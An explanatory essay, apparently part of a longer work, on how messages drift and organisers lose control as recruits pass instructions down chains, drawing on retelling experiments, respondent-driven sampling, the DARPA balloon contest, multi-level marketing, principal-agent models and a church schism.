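| Threatening | Advantage | No difference | No difference | No difference |

Only the negative detail improved recall on every measure. The threatening detail seems to have made people remember more of the surrounding story without being especially memorable itself, and the disgusting detail did the opposite. Even the result for negativity may reflect the particular stories used, because people rated the two versions of the negative story further apart in negativity than they rated the other pairs in disgust or threat.

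Acerbi suggests that such biases are stronger in retelling than in sharing because retelling requires memory. If he is right, Ben's conversation at the gate is more likely than a forwarded post to favour the lurid version. People may also remember something well but not want their friends to see them share it. Participants said they would share in 482 of 1,800 cases when anonymous but only 322 of 1,800 with friends, though nobody actually posted anything.

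### Copied posts on Facebook

Before Facebook had a share button, its users spread a message by copying the text and posting it as their own, so anyone could edit it along the way. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) traced 4,087 such messages through more than 460 million copies. They define the mutation rate as the proportion of copies that introduce a new edit. One of the most successful posts began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to make it their status for the rest of the day. Its mutation rate was 0.11, so 89% of copies were exact. At that rate, about 70% of texts would be unchanged after three copyings. The few posts with rates above 0.5 mostly asked for edits, such as adding the reader's place of birth.

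Copying preserves a message far better than speech does, but it doesn't prevent selection. Most edits made little difference to how often people copied a post, but some clearly helped, and many of these had nothing to do with the message. Variants with the phrase "please post this as" or "paste if you agree" did much better than variants of the same post without it. Posts that challenged the reader, with lines like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will", averaged about 11 copies per variant, compared with 7 for variants overall. An originator who judges versions of an appeal by how far they spread may therefore be favoring the ones that nag readers to share them.

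Some versions of the health care post also reversed its political message. Adamic and colleagues placed users on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), based on the politics given in their profiles. Users who posted the health care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version about nobody having to go without a beer averaged 0.22. For versions saying that no one should die "because the government is involved with health care" or "because Obamacare rations their healthcare", the averages were 0.88 and 0.96. By opposing the reform that the original appeared to support, these last two versions reached people who would never have copied the original.

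Users had the text in front of them, so these changes can't have come from memory. Some people altered the post because they disagreed with it or thought of a joke, and the drift formula leaves out both motives. The study covers only one kind of message on one platform, and *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that the share button has since made copying and pasting largely obsolete. People still reword what they pass on. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) proposes that rewording keeps conspiracy claims going by making them seem new and by reviving dormant ones. But Adamic and colleagues found no overall link between a post's mutation rate and its total number of copies.

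### Do messages always become more extreme?

Several experiments suggest that retold messages become angrier and more alarming, though not necessarily every one. Penn Today's *Facts fake news* reports that Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim analysed data from 11,000 participants and found that people who retell news pick out some facts, add their own interpretation and lean towards the negative. *Retelling of Stories Increases Bias* (Schneier, 2014) describes an experiment in which 196 students retold a story about a dispute between two groups of young people. The original blamed both groups equally, but the accounts became more biased with retelling.

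The triclosan chains are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. Their participants already leaned toward seeing danger, averaging 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale, so drift toward prior belief would also have made the messages more alarming. Separating the two explanations would require running the same experiment with people who start out trusting the chemical. If their messages also became more alarming, that would suggest a general preference for bad news.

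Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, came closer by varying the topic. In seven chains people wrote to one another about nuclear energy, and in seven about food additives, which they dreaded less. All the chains began with balanced articles. The share of negative statements rose along the nuclear chains but did not rise significantly along the food-additive chains. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, and seven chains per topic are too few to settle whether the audience's fears set the direction. People who said they knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages, as one would expect if a lack of knowledge leaves more room for preconceptions.

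People probably do prefer negative details, given Acerbi's results. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* also found that people transmitted negative emotional information especially well, but not positive emotional information. Acerbi notes that other experiments have found an advantage for emotional content of either kind, so a hopeful appeal may still spread.

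Retelling does not always exaggerate a message. The widest fish became narrower, and after a retelling, confident forecasts seemed less certain and doubtful ones more certain. An organiser whose demands are more radical than the neighbours expect risks having the message toned down, which for some purposes is as bad as exaggeration. Exaggeration is most likely when the audience already leans the same way as the message, or when a few people with fixed views do much of the retelling. Recruiters tend to approach people like themselves, and in the triclosan simulation, amplification was strongest in groups that agreed from the start.

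Seeing the original source may make retold messages more accurate without making them less negative. At the sixth position, Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two and gave one participant the original balanced articles as well as the latest message. Participants who saw the articles distorted 20% of what they passed on, compared with 61% for the others, and added many more new statements. In the nuclear chains, their messages were still more negative than the first person's, and not detectably less negative than those of participants who hadn't seen the articles. With only seven chains, the test could have missed a moderate improvement. If the result holds, an email from the organiser might correct Chloe's idea of when the vote is and whom to write to, but leave her as angry with the council as Ben had made her.

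## Who joins in later generations and why

Suppose Ana recruits Ben and Ben recruits Chloe, and each recruiter passes on the organiser's leaflet, explains it accurately and checks that the new recruit understands it. The campaign's goals can still shift, because Ana and Ben each chose someone they knew, and the organiser had no say in either choice. Chloe may have joined because she likes Ben, was offered money or enjoys the company at meetings. She could know the leaflet by heart and still vote against the organiser when the campaign decides what to do next.

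### A survey that recruits its own participants

Detailed records of who recruits whom come from respondent-driven sampling, a survey method that the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997. Researchers use it to study groups that have no membership list, such as drug users and sex workers. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Gile, Johnston and Salganik, 2012) describes the usual procedure. Researchers interview five to ten people, known as seeds, and give each a fixed number of coupons, usually three, to pass to others in the same group. Anyone who brings in a coupon gets an interview and coupons of their own. In the 12 studies Gile and colleagues examined, all in the Dominican Republic, participants received the equivalent of $9 for a first interview and $3 for each person they recruited.

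The seeds are whoever the researchers could find, so one would expect the sample to be badly biased towards people like the seeds. The method's defenders argue that if a chain is long enough, the mix of people joining no longer depends on the seeds. They model recruitment as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Here the state is the type of person who has just joined, so the type of each recruit depends only on the type of their recruiter.

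Suppose the bus campaign attracts two types of people. Riders want the evening buses, while opponents of the council mostly want to see it lose. Riders find 70% of their recruits among other riders, and opponents find 20% of theirs among riders. If *pₙ* is the share of riders in generation *n*, then

*pₙ₊₁ = 0.7pₙ + 0.2(1 − pₙ) = 0.2 + 0.5pₙ*

Each handover halves the gap between the share and 0.4, where the share stops changing. Suppose also that 80% of riders but only 20% of opponents would accept the council's compromise.

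| Generation | Riders, if the organiser recruited only riders | Riders, if the organiser recruited only opponents | Would accept the compromise, if the organiser recruited only riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 55% | 30% | 53% |
| 4 | 48% | 35% | 49% |
| 5 | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| 6 | 42% | 39% | 45% |
| Long run | 40% | 40% | 44% |

Most of the fourth generation would reject a compromise that most of the first would have accepted, although nobody has garbled the message or changed their mind. If everyone recruits two others, just over half of the whole campaign would reject it by the fifth generation. By the sixth, the organiser's choice of first recruits has little effect on who joins. The arithmetic is the same as for a message drifting towards prior belief, except that this drift is caused by whom people know.

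*Telephone peer recruitment and interviewing during a respondent-driven sampling (RDS) survey* explains that researchers often cite two results to justify the method, and the example shows both. The mix of participants settles at the same equilibrium whoever the seeds were, and the gap from that equilibrium shrinks geometrically, by a constant factor at each wave.

How fast the difference shrinks depends on homophily, the tendency of people to have friends like themselves. If riders and opponents each found 95% of their recruits among their own type, 59% of the original difference would remain after five handovers, compared with 3% in the table. In simulations in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009), stronger homophily left far more bias in the results when all the seeds came from one group. An originator who wants later generations to resemble the first might therefore do best in a close-knit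 community, though recruitment may be harder to extend beyond it.

The equilibrium also depends on who recruits most. If each opponent brought in two people and each rider only one, riders would settle at about 28% instead of 40%. A survey can limit this effect by giving each person at most three coupons, but a campaign would probably welcome a member who brought in thirty people.

Even when everyone recruits at the same rate, the equilibrium over-represents well-connected townspeople. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (Verdery, Mouw and colleagues, 2015) explains that, in the long run, a chain that moves at random between acquaintances reaches each person in proportion to the number of people they know. Somebody with 20 acquaintances in the group is ten times as likely to turn up as somebody with two. Survey researchers correct for this by asking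 participants how many people they know and giving the well-connected less weight, but a movement can't reweight its members. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021), which covers 53 samples, found that the numbers of contacts people report are severely skewed, so the effect could be large.

### How well real chains fit the model

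The model allows a chain to return to the same person, but real recruiters can run out of new people. Three of the 12 Dominican samples stopped short of their target because the last participants could find nobody new. In six of the 12, at least a quarter of those who came back for a second interview had offered a coupon to someone who had already taken part. Even so, most estimates moved by no more than one percentage point when Gile and colleagues corrected for the limited size of the population.

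A harder test is to use the method on a population whose make-up is already known. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, did this in 25 Ugandan villages, where a yearly census covered all 2,402 male heads of household. Recruitment from ten seeds produced a sample of 927 men that matched the population in most respects but had too few young men and too few richer ones. Recruiters reported whom they had approached, so the researchers could look for the step at which each group dropped out.

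Young men were missing mainly because recruiters were less likely to invite them. Recruiters reported offering coupons to 33% of men aged 50 or over but only 18% of those in their twenties. Interviews suggested that villagers didn't regard an unmarried man without children as the head of a household, even if the census listed him as one. So the recruiters were applying their own idea of who was eligible, and may have thought they were following the instructions exactly.

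Richer men were missing partly because they were less likely to come when asked. Of those offered a coupon, 69% of the richest group took part, compared with 85% of the poorest. The reward was a kilo of soap, half a kilo of salt or four school notebooks, worth about a dollar, which probably meant less to a richer man. The evidence for this difference by wealth is weaker than for the difference by age, and only two thirds of the recruiters came back to say whom they had approached.

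A reward can also attract people who don't belong in the group. Goel and Salganik (2009) note that people who don't use drugs commonly try to get into studies of injecting drug users to earn the money. A campaign that paid its members would have the same problem, and these people would be harder to spot because there is no test for whether someone cares about its cause.

Choosing the first recruits well gives researchers only partial control over who joins later. *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling* (2015) distinguishes homophily, the tendency of people to know others like themselves, from preferential recruitment, the tendency to favour certain types of people among those they know. Researchers can sometimes reduce the effects of homophily by choosing varied first recruits. Preferential recruitment is harder to reduce because the participants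 control it, and researchers can't tell the two apart using only a list of who recruited whom.

The assumption that only the recruiter's type matters also failed in all 215 university and school networks on which Verdery and colleagues tested it. If Ana and Ben are both riders, for example, the chain may have entered a housing estate where everybody depends on the bus, so Chloe is more likely to be a rider than Ben's type alone would suggest. As a result, the usual formulas understate how much one sample can differ from another. Most of the samples the researchers simulated on these networks still passed a test of the assumption, so someone with only the recruitment records would not have noticed a problem.

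*Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* points out that many field studies don't report enough to check whether they meet the method's conditions, so it remains unclear how often they do. The originator's first choices probably lose influence, as the model predicts, but the model is much less reliable for predicting how quickly this happens and what mix of members will result.

### Ten red balloons

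For some tasks, it doesn't matter who joins or why. On December 5, 2009, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed public sites across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had heard of the contest only a few days earlier, won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

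Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, describe how the team did it. They set aside $4,000 for each balloon and promised half of it to the finder. Whoever had invited the finder would get $1,000, whoever had invited that person $500, and so on, halving at each step:

*payment to someone k steps above the finder = $2,000 / 2ᵏ*

If Ana had invited Ben, Ben had invited Chloe, and Chloe had found a balloon, Chloe would have received $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Ana $500. The payments for one balloon would always total less than $4,000, however long the chain, and the team gave the remainder to charity.

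A flat reward of $4,000 for the finder would have discouraged people from spreading the word, since every new recruit would have been a competitor. Under the MIT scheme, Chloe's payment didn't depend on how many people were above her in the chain, so she gained nothing by cutting Ben out and signing up separately. Ben also had a reason to want Chloe to recruit others. If payments had stopped after two people, he would have done best to tell everyone he knew and then try to keep them quiet, as team member Galen Pickard explains in MIT News' *A social network that ballooned*. A finder could have invented a string of false recruiters and collected their shares too, but the team found no sign that anyone had succeeded.

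Pickard and colleagues report that the team signed up almost 4,400 people in the roughly 36 hours before the balloons went up. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, which compares three of the teams, puts the total at more than 5,000. These people formed 845 separate trees, the largest with 602 members and the deepest with 14 levels. Excluding those who joined alone and brought in no one, about 56% of participants recruited nobody, compared with 91% in an earlier study of people recommending a newsletter.

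Pickard and colleagues also report an average of 0.80 recruits per person. This figure mostly reflects the size of the trees, which averaged about five people. Everyone in a tree except the person at the top has exactly one recruiter, so the average for any finite set of trees must be below 1. The 0.80 therefore can't show that a chain is dying out, as an *R* below 1 usually does. The 845 people at the top had no recruiter other than the team, which had advertised on busy websites, so the network was partly a hub.

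The payments may not fully explain the win. A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute promised its winnings to charity, recruited about 1,400 people over three weeks and found nine of the ten balloons within nine hours. It had no record of anyone reporting the tenth.

Many of the reports that reached the MIT team were false. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* counts more than 200 submissions, of which 30 to 40 were accurate, whereas Pickard told MIT News that about half were inaccurate. Some of the false reports came from rival teams, who said afterwards that they had enjoyed sending them. The MIT team sorted the reports by hand. People who had seen the same balloon described its position slightly differently, while faked reports tended to repeat one location exactly. Some faked photographs also lacked the DARPA official and banner that were present at each site, which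 the agency hadn't announced in advance.

The team could cope with this because the goal was a single fact that it could check, and DARPA told teams which of their guesses were right. Recruits didn't have to agree with MIT about anything. They only had to know to look for a red balloon, where to report it, and what the payments were, which was simple enough to explain accurately in a hurried conversation. Anyone who wanted a share had to register on the team's website, where they could read the offer for themselves, and their sightings went straight to the team instead of back up the chain. The effort ended within days, before members had time to develop other goals. A single act is the least demanding kind of aim, but even contests of this general type can fail. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a retrospective on the balloon challenge, cites a report on a later DARPA contest, CLIQR,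 that had no winner.

### When recruiting is the product

Multi-level marketing companies sell goods through participants who usually receive no wage. Participants may earn money by reselling the products and from commissions and bonuses, which often depend on what their "downline" (their recruits, their recruits' recruits and so on) buys. The Direct Selling Association, the industry's trade body, counted 14.6 million participants in the United States in 2022.

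Suppose Ben sells vitamins for such a company and tells Chloe that she will soon earn enough to leave her job. She buys a cupboard full of stock and can't sell it. In the balloon contest, Ben earned nothing from Chloe unless she or someone below her found a balloon. In the vitamin business, he can earn a commission on the stock she bought, and Ana may earn one too, even though Chloe has lost money. Ben and Ana therefore both gain from making the business sound better than it is.

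This incentive can change a sales force even if no individual seller becomes less honest. For example, an honest seller and one who exaggerates might start at the same time, with recruits copying whoever recruited them. If each honest seller recruits one person and each exaggerator recruits two, then after three handovers eight of the nine newest sellers exaggerate. Nobody has measured the real difference in recruiting success, but even a small difference would matter over enough generations.

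Participants' earnings are better documented. In *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*, a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Hudson, Dickey and colleagues (2024) analysed statements from 70 companies about what they pay participants. The vast majority of participants received $1,000 or less a year, usually before expenses, and many received nothing. According to the FTC's summary for consumers, most participants in at least 17 of the companies made no money.

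The earnings promised in sales pitches can far exceed these figures. The FTC has brought cases accusing companies of telling recruits they could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, while the companies' own statements showed that most people made little or nothing. In a case against the health and wellness company Forever Living, it accused both the company and two executives of using deceptive earnings claims. The exaggeration may therefore start with the company itself, not only with sellers it has failed to control.

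People may also join because they want the products for themselves. The Direct Selling Association describes 7.9 million of the 14.6 million participants as "discount buyers" of this kind. If this is right, more than half of the people in these sales forces never meant to sell anything. Hudson and colleagues question the description because the association counts another 33.1 million people separately as "preferred customers" and doesn't explain why anyone who signed up as a participant should be treated as a customer.

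To keep sellers honest, two of the income disclosure statements require them to show a copy to any prospective recruit whenever they discuss income. This ought to work better than asking sellers to remember the figures, because the recruit reads the company's own account. One former participant in such a business told the FTC that they would never have signed up had they seen that only 0.01% of participants earned six figures.

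There is little evidence that the rules achieve much. Hudson and colleagues did not study what sellers tell recruits, so their report doesn't show how often anyone follows the rules. FTC staff checked the websites of more than 600 companies, and only 79 published an income disclosure statement. At least 63 of the 70 statements in the final review include a warning that the incomes shown may not be typical, but the warning is usually less prominent than the incomes. People tend to leave out this kind of caveat when they retell something.

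A more basic fault is that many of the statements leave out some participants. Only 11 of the 70 clearly include everyone in their main figures. Another 29 leave out everyone who earned no commission or similar income, and 24 leave out people the company considers inactive. In one statement, a table puts more than 80% of participants in the lowest rank, with an average income of $528 a year. According to the text above the table, 52% of participants earned no commission, and the table doesn't count them. A seller who followed the rule exactly would give Chloe a table that omits more than half of the people in her position.

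## How control weakens when recruits direct other recruits

Ben can understand an instruction and still do something else. Suppose Ana tells him that the organiser wants him to find four neighbours who will each write a polite letter to a councillor, and that nobody should write until the new timetable is out. He repeats this back correctly. Two weeks later, only one neighbour has written, and her letter is mostly about the need for a pedestrian crossing.

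Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, here the organiser, wants something done, and the agent who is supposed to do it knows more about what happened. Ben may want something different from the organiser, such as a crossing outside his own house. He may have made less effort than he claimed, asking one neighbour and telling Ana he had asked four. Or he may just have used his discretion. Nobody told him which neighbours to ask, so he asked the one he knew best, who happens to care about crossings.

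These problems get worse as levels are added. Interests diverge further because each person adds an aim of their own to the task. If Ana hopes to stand for the council and has asked Ben to get her name mentioned, the neighbour's letter has to serve Ana, Ben and the organiser. Low effort spreads downwards because part of Ana's job is to check on Ben, and if she never asks how the letters are going, he has less reason to chase them. The organiser may not find out, because the people who report on the work are the ones who were supposed to do it.

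Discretion adds up even when everyone behaves reasonably. The organiser might say a few days' delay doesn't matter. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each take three days, the letter goes out nine days late and misses the vote.

Interests can differ widely even in a well-run campaign. Enos and Hersh (2015), in *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers*, surveyed people working on Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. Those talking to swing voters held more extreme views, cared about unusual issues and misjudged what the voters wanted. Enos and Hersh found little evidence that the campaign could control them. But a survey of workers' opinions can't show how much those opinions affected what they said to voters.

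### The same fraction at every level

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put these losses into a single number. Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every level and nobody lower down recovers what somebody higher up has lost, then

*fraction of the originator's intentions carried out after n levels = αⁿ*

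With α at 0.9, Ana carries out 90% of what the organiser wants, Ben 81% and Chloe 73%. With α at 0.7, the figures are 70%, 49% and 34%. For Chloe to carry out half, α has to be at least about 0.79. Williamson drew on Bartlett's retelling experiments, but α can cover unwillingness as well as misunderstanding. α measures how much of what the organiser wants gets done, while handover fidelity, *f*, is the chance that a recruit is faithful.

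Williamson used the model to explain why firms don't grow forever. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels, and each new level loses a further share of the owner's intentions and adds to the wage bill. Mookherjee's (2009) survey of the field, *Incentives in Hierarchies*, shows that the best size is finite whenever α is below 1. An unpaid campaign has no wage bill to limit its growth, so it could keep growing long after most of its members' work had stopped serving the organiser.

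One bad link can ruin the result. If Ana and Chloe each carry out 90% of what they should but Ben manages only 30%, then 24% survives, however conscientious Chloe is. It is also doubtful that α is constant. It may fall in later generations, whose members have less in common with the organiser, or rise if the parts of the task that Ana passes on are the ones everybody enjoys. A percentage also doesn't show which part of the task was lost. Losing the instruction to leave Councillor Hale alone, even if it is only 10% of the task, could do more damage than losing half of the letters.

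### Losses when everyone wants the same thing

*Organizational Design and Error Propagation* (Breitmoser, Xue and colleagues, 2023), an experiment from the University of Queensland and partner universities, comes close to testing the arithmetic directly. It put 252 participants at Wuhan University into chains of nine. The first person had 20 seconds to copy a string of 12 characters, the second copied the first person's version, and so on. Nobody had any reason to want a wrong answer. Some participants won 50 yuan if their own copy matched the original, and others won it only if the ninth person's copy did. In half the groups, people could also pay 3 or 15 yuan to see the original.

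| Who earned the prize | Copied correctly what they saw | Original intact at third person | Original intact at ninth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the final copy was right | 94% | 79% | 61% |
| Each person, if their own copy was right | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| Final copy, with the original for sale | 96% | 85% | 86% |
| Own copy, with the original for sale | 97% | 89% | 88% |

If 94% of copies are correct at each step, Williamson's formula predicts that 57% of strings will survive nine steps. At 96%, it predicts 69%. The actual figures were close, at 61% and 68%. A difference of two percentage points in accuracy per person grew to seven points by the end of the chain. Neither difference was statistically reliable, although paying people for their own copies did seem to help across all positions.

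Hardly anyone slacked, and people's effort had little to do with how accurate they thought the others in the chain were. Theory had predicted that pay would have a much larger effect, because someone whose prize depends on eight other people should conclude that the chain will probably fail and stop trying.

Access to the original mattered more than the pay scheme. (Another table in the paper gives the last two figures in the final column as 80% and 85%, which doesn't change this conclusion.) Access worked best when it was cheap. Among people who were paid for their own copies, 92% of strings reached the end intact when a look at the original cost 3 yuan, compared with 85% when it cost 15. But people judged poorly when they needed to look. At the ninth position, those who had received a wrong string left it unchecked about 60% of the time, and most of those who paid to look already had the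 right one. Direct contact with the organiser might have the same weakness, because Chloe will ring to check the date of the vote only if she suspects that Ben got it wrong.

### Checks that nobody can predict

Following orders, unlike copying a string, can involve conflicting interests. People may prefer to do less, or something else, so a superior has to check on them. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied to Williamson in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that checking can stop the loss of control from limiting an organisation's size, but only if people can't tell when they will be checked.

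Suppose first that Ben knows when Ana is watching and works only then. To get an hour of work from him, she has to watch him for an hour. If she too works only when watched, the organiser has to spend that hour watching her. However many levels there are, the organisation can't do more hours of work than the organiser has hours to supervise.

Now suppose that Ana checks on ten recruits at random and docks the pay of anyone she catches idling. She can watch each recruit only a tenth of the time, but none of them knows when, so they all have a reason to keep working. The organiser checks on Ana in the same way. Because each level needs only the one above to check it, Calvo and Wellisz could add as many levels as they liked. People still slack a little, but no more at the tenth level than at the first.

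This result holds because the supervisors in the model only supervise. If Ana slacks, Ben faces fewer checks, but his work doesn't otherwise suffer. Mookherjee describes a later model by the economist Yingyi Qian in which a supervisor's slacking reduces output directly, and the losses multiply again. He objects that Qian never explains why slacking should have this direct effect. In a recruitment chain the reason is fairly obvious, since Ana also passes on the instructions and chooses the recruits. Williamson's formula is therefore probably the better guide to recruitment chains, even if Calvo and Wellisz are right about factories.

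Their result also requires checks that come without warning and show what the person really did. Someone has to check the supervisors, the supervisors must report honestly, and the people they catch must have something to lose. Mookherjee points out that in models of this sort the owner still contracts with each worker directly. The organiser, who may not know that Chloe exists, can't set her reward or visit her unannounced.

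Honest reporting may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Mookherjee summarises a model by Jean Tirole in which a worker bribes a supervisor to keep quiet, so the two act together against the owner. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor for incriminating evidence and by reducing what the worker gains from hiding it. But the supervisor may want extra pay for the uncertainty, and the worker then has less reason to try hard. Ana doesn't need a bribe to cover for Ben. They were colleagues before the campaign began, and she would probably rather tell the organiser that the letters are going well than get Ben into trouble.

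People can exploit private information without colluding. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) model a firm whose members profit from such information, and the resulting inefficiency depends partly on how many levels the firm has.

### Results, methods and restraint

A supervisor with limited time also has to decide what to check. William Ouchi, an organisation theorist, distinguished between controlling results, by measuring what people produce, and controlling behaviour, by watching how they work and holding them to rules. In the 1970s Ouchi compared the two using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. Control of results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control of behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels, which Ouchi explained by saying that it depends on local conditions.

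The questionnaires were about how managers controlled people, so they can't show whether anyone obeyed. A manager whose boss checks sales figures will probably check the sales figures of the people below, but sales may still fall. The contrast still makes sense, because a number means much the same at every level, while Ana can't supervise Ben's manner on the doorstep by applying the rules the organiser uses to supervise hers.

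An organiser might tell recruits to get forty letters to the council, be polite, wait for the timetable and leave Councillor Hale alone. The first instruction is about results, the second is about method, and the last two are about restraint. Restraint is especially hard to supervise because a recruit who obeys produces nothing to count. If the organiser sees forty letters and hears nothing about Hale, either everyone has left her alone or someone has approached her and nobody has reported it.

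Pressure for results can make this worse, since the quickest way to get forty letters is to start early and write to everyone. The organiser can check some methods through their results, for example by asking for a copy of each letter and reading it for rudeness, but the copies wouldn't show what was said at the party.

There is some evidence that armed groups show less restraint when their leaders are weak. In *Explaining Terrorism*, Abrahms and Potter argue that foot soldiers have stronger incentives than their leaders to harm civilians. In their sample of militant organisations in the Middle East and North Africa, groups without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. This comparison alone can't establish the cause, because groups that want to attack civilians might also be the ones that never build a central leadership. Abrahms and Potter therefore also examine what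 happens when a group's leadership weakens, and they take the result as support for their argument.

### Secrecy against supervision

Good supervision leaves records, and anything that helps leaders keep track of members can also help the police. Shapiro (2013), in *The terrorist's dilemma*, argues that covert violent groups have faced this trade-off between control and secrecy since the 1880s.

Terrorist organisations often have trouble controlling their members, and they do not avoid this by admitting only fanatics. In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) examined 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in such organisations. Fifty-seven described substantial conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned monitoring that could expose the group. Captured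 papers also suggest such conflicts. In one letter from the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander rebuked an explosives expert for keeping the change from his family's air fare.

Shapiro and Siegel suggest that leaders take the risk of keeping written records because an operation can fail through bad luck as easily as through laziness, so they need a track record to judge a member. Leaders also have few possible replacements, so expelling anyone hurts the group, and when a leader is killed or captured, the group loses any knowledge of its members that he hadn't written down. In 1986, however, French police seized a cache of documents from the Basque separatist group ETA and used it in a series of damaging raids. When they caught one of its leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of the organisation.

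Memoirs are an uneven source because only survivors write them, and many want to look good. Shapiro and Siegel think that these writers would, if anything, leave out paperwork because it bores readers. If so, 25 is an undercount. The trade-off between secrecy and control doesn't depend on the exact number. An originator who wants to stay hidden can't easily make surprise checks on strangers or keep files on their performance, so secrecy tends to loosen control over later generations. Closer supervision creates more evidence and more people who can describe the originator.

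### Employees and volunteers

The subordinates in Williamson's model and in Calvo and Wellisz's are employees. A firm can pay them, dock their pay or dismiss them, but volunteers have no wage to lose and can leave whenever they like.

Even when incentives are paid in money, much depends on who receives it. Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022), in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, ran an experiment with 372 public health units in Sierra Leone, each with a supervisor and about eight workers who visited households. On top of fixed salaries, the researchers offered about $0.25 for each visit a worker reported, paid entirely to the worker, entirely to the supervisor, or half to each.

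| Who received the payment | Visits per household in six months |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 |
| Worker only | 7.4 |
| Supervisor only | 7.4 |
| Half each | 8.7 |

Paying only the supervisors raised the number of visits, probably because they trained and advised the workers more. But they passed on less than a tenth of the money, so an originator who rewards only first-generation recruits can't count on them to share the reward with later ones. Who received the payment also affected how much the people at the top could find out. Workers reported 90% of their visits when they received the full payment, but only 41% when the supervisor did. False reports were rare because the researchers checked extensively with households, which a distant originator might not be able to do.

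Volunteers shirk too, even though they chose the cause. In *Political Activists as Free Riders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2023) worked with a major European party during a national election and told a random selection of canvassers how many of their peers intended to canvass. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought canvassed less. A movement that publicizes its size may therefore get less from each member. In *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems*, Chewning, Green and colleagues (2024) used interviews and experiments and found that campaigns worry more about volunteers shirking than about their going off-message. That priority may be misplaced if going off-message is harder to notice.

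The freedom to leave can sometimes help the organiser. A volunteer who dislikes an order may leave, whereas an employee who needs the wages may stay and carry it out badly. But one person's departure can lead a whole branch to leave. A firm that dismisses Ana replaces her and still employs Ben, but if the organiser falls out with her, Ben may leave because she was his reason for joining, and Chloe may follow him. This gives the organiser a reason to tolerate a good deal from Ana, much as the leaders in Shapiro and Siegel's memoirs had to tolerate unreliable members whom they couldn't replace.

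Campaigns can still control volunteers. In early 2012 the Obama campaign had volunteers call about 345,000 numbers in 19 states and try to persuade whoever answered. Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, reports that they "largely stuck to the assigned script", even though the campaign turned nobody away. Paid staff managed volunteer team leaders, who were responsible for the other volunteers. A completed call raised Obama's share of the vote against Mitt Romney, his Republican opponent, by about five percentage points in surveys taken a few days later. The calls worked even though Enos and Hersh found that the same campaign's workers held unrepresentative views.

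The campaign achieved this by doing much of what Calvo and Wellisz require and by not relying on the chain alone. National training directors travelled from state to state to rehearse the script, and paid staff trained many of those who missed the sessions. Nearly everyone called from a local phone bank, where a team leader could presumably overhear them, and the results went to headquarters every night. The campaign also used the script to suggest that volunteers read out only the points they believed in most firmly, since they were most likely to resist the others. Nothing in the script required them to do what they had joined the campaign to prevent, whereas Chloe would have to do that if she were ordered to accept the council's compromise.

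## How movements split

If the organiser accepts the council's compromise and asks everyone to stop writing letters, some members will carry on. Chloe may not have heard about the compromise, or may have come to see the campaign as a protest against the council in general. This is still gradual drift, because nobody has decided to leave, everyone still regards the organiser as head of the campaign, and a clear email might persuade many of those still writing to stop.

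In a split, a faction leaves with its own leader and members, and claims to have the true message. For example, Ben announces that the organiser has sold out, and he and forty others start the Real Bus Campaign. An email from the organiser is unlikely to help, because Ben's group rejects the organiser's right to say what the campaign is for.

### From disagreement to departure

A split usually begins with two readings of the same message. "Save the evening buses" could mean getting the best available deal or refusing to give up a single stop. Members can hold both readings for years, and the balance between them may shift unnoticed as new people join.

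Then a dispute forces people to choose. The council makes its offer, and the organiser has to accept or reject it. Those who dislike the answer need someone else to follow, and Ben is well placed because he recruited many of them and has their phone numbers. Once they look to him for instructions, the campaign has two authorities. Finally, Ben's group walks out or the organiser expels it.

The Methodist Episcopal Church in the United States went through these steps over six decades. According to *Explaining schism in American protestant denominations, 1890-1990* (Sutton and Chaves, 2004), the church's northern and southern members disagreed about slavery from its founding in 1784. In 1816 its General Conference agreed that no slaveholder could hold church office if his state allowed him to free his slaves. This compromise held until 1844, when a southern bishop acquired slaves through inheritance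 and marriage. Georgia law barred him from freeing them, so he had not broken the rule, but the Conference tried to remove him anyway. Southern delegates objected fiercely, and in 1846 they formed a separate church.

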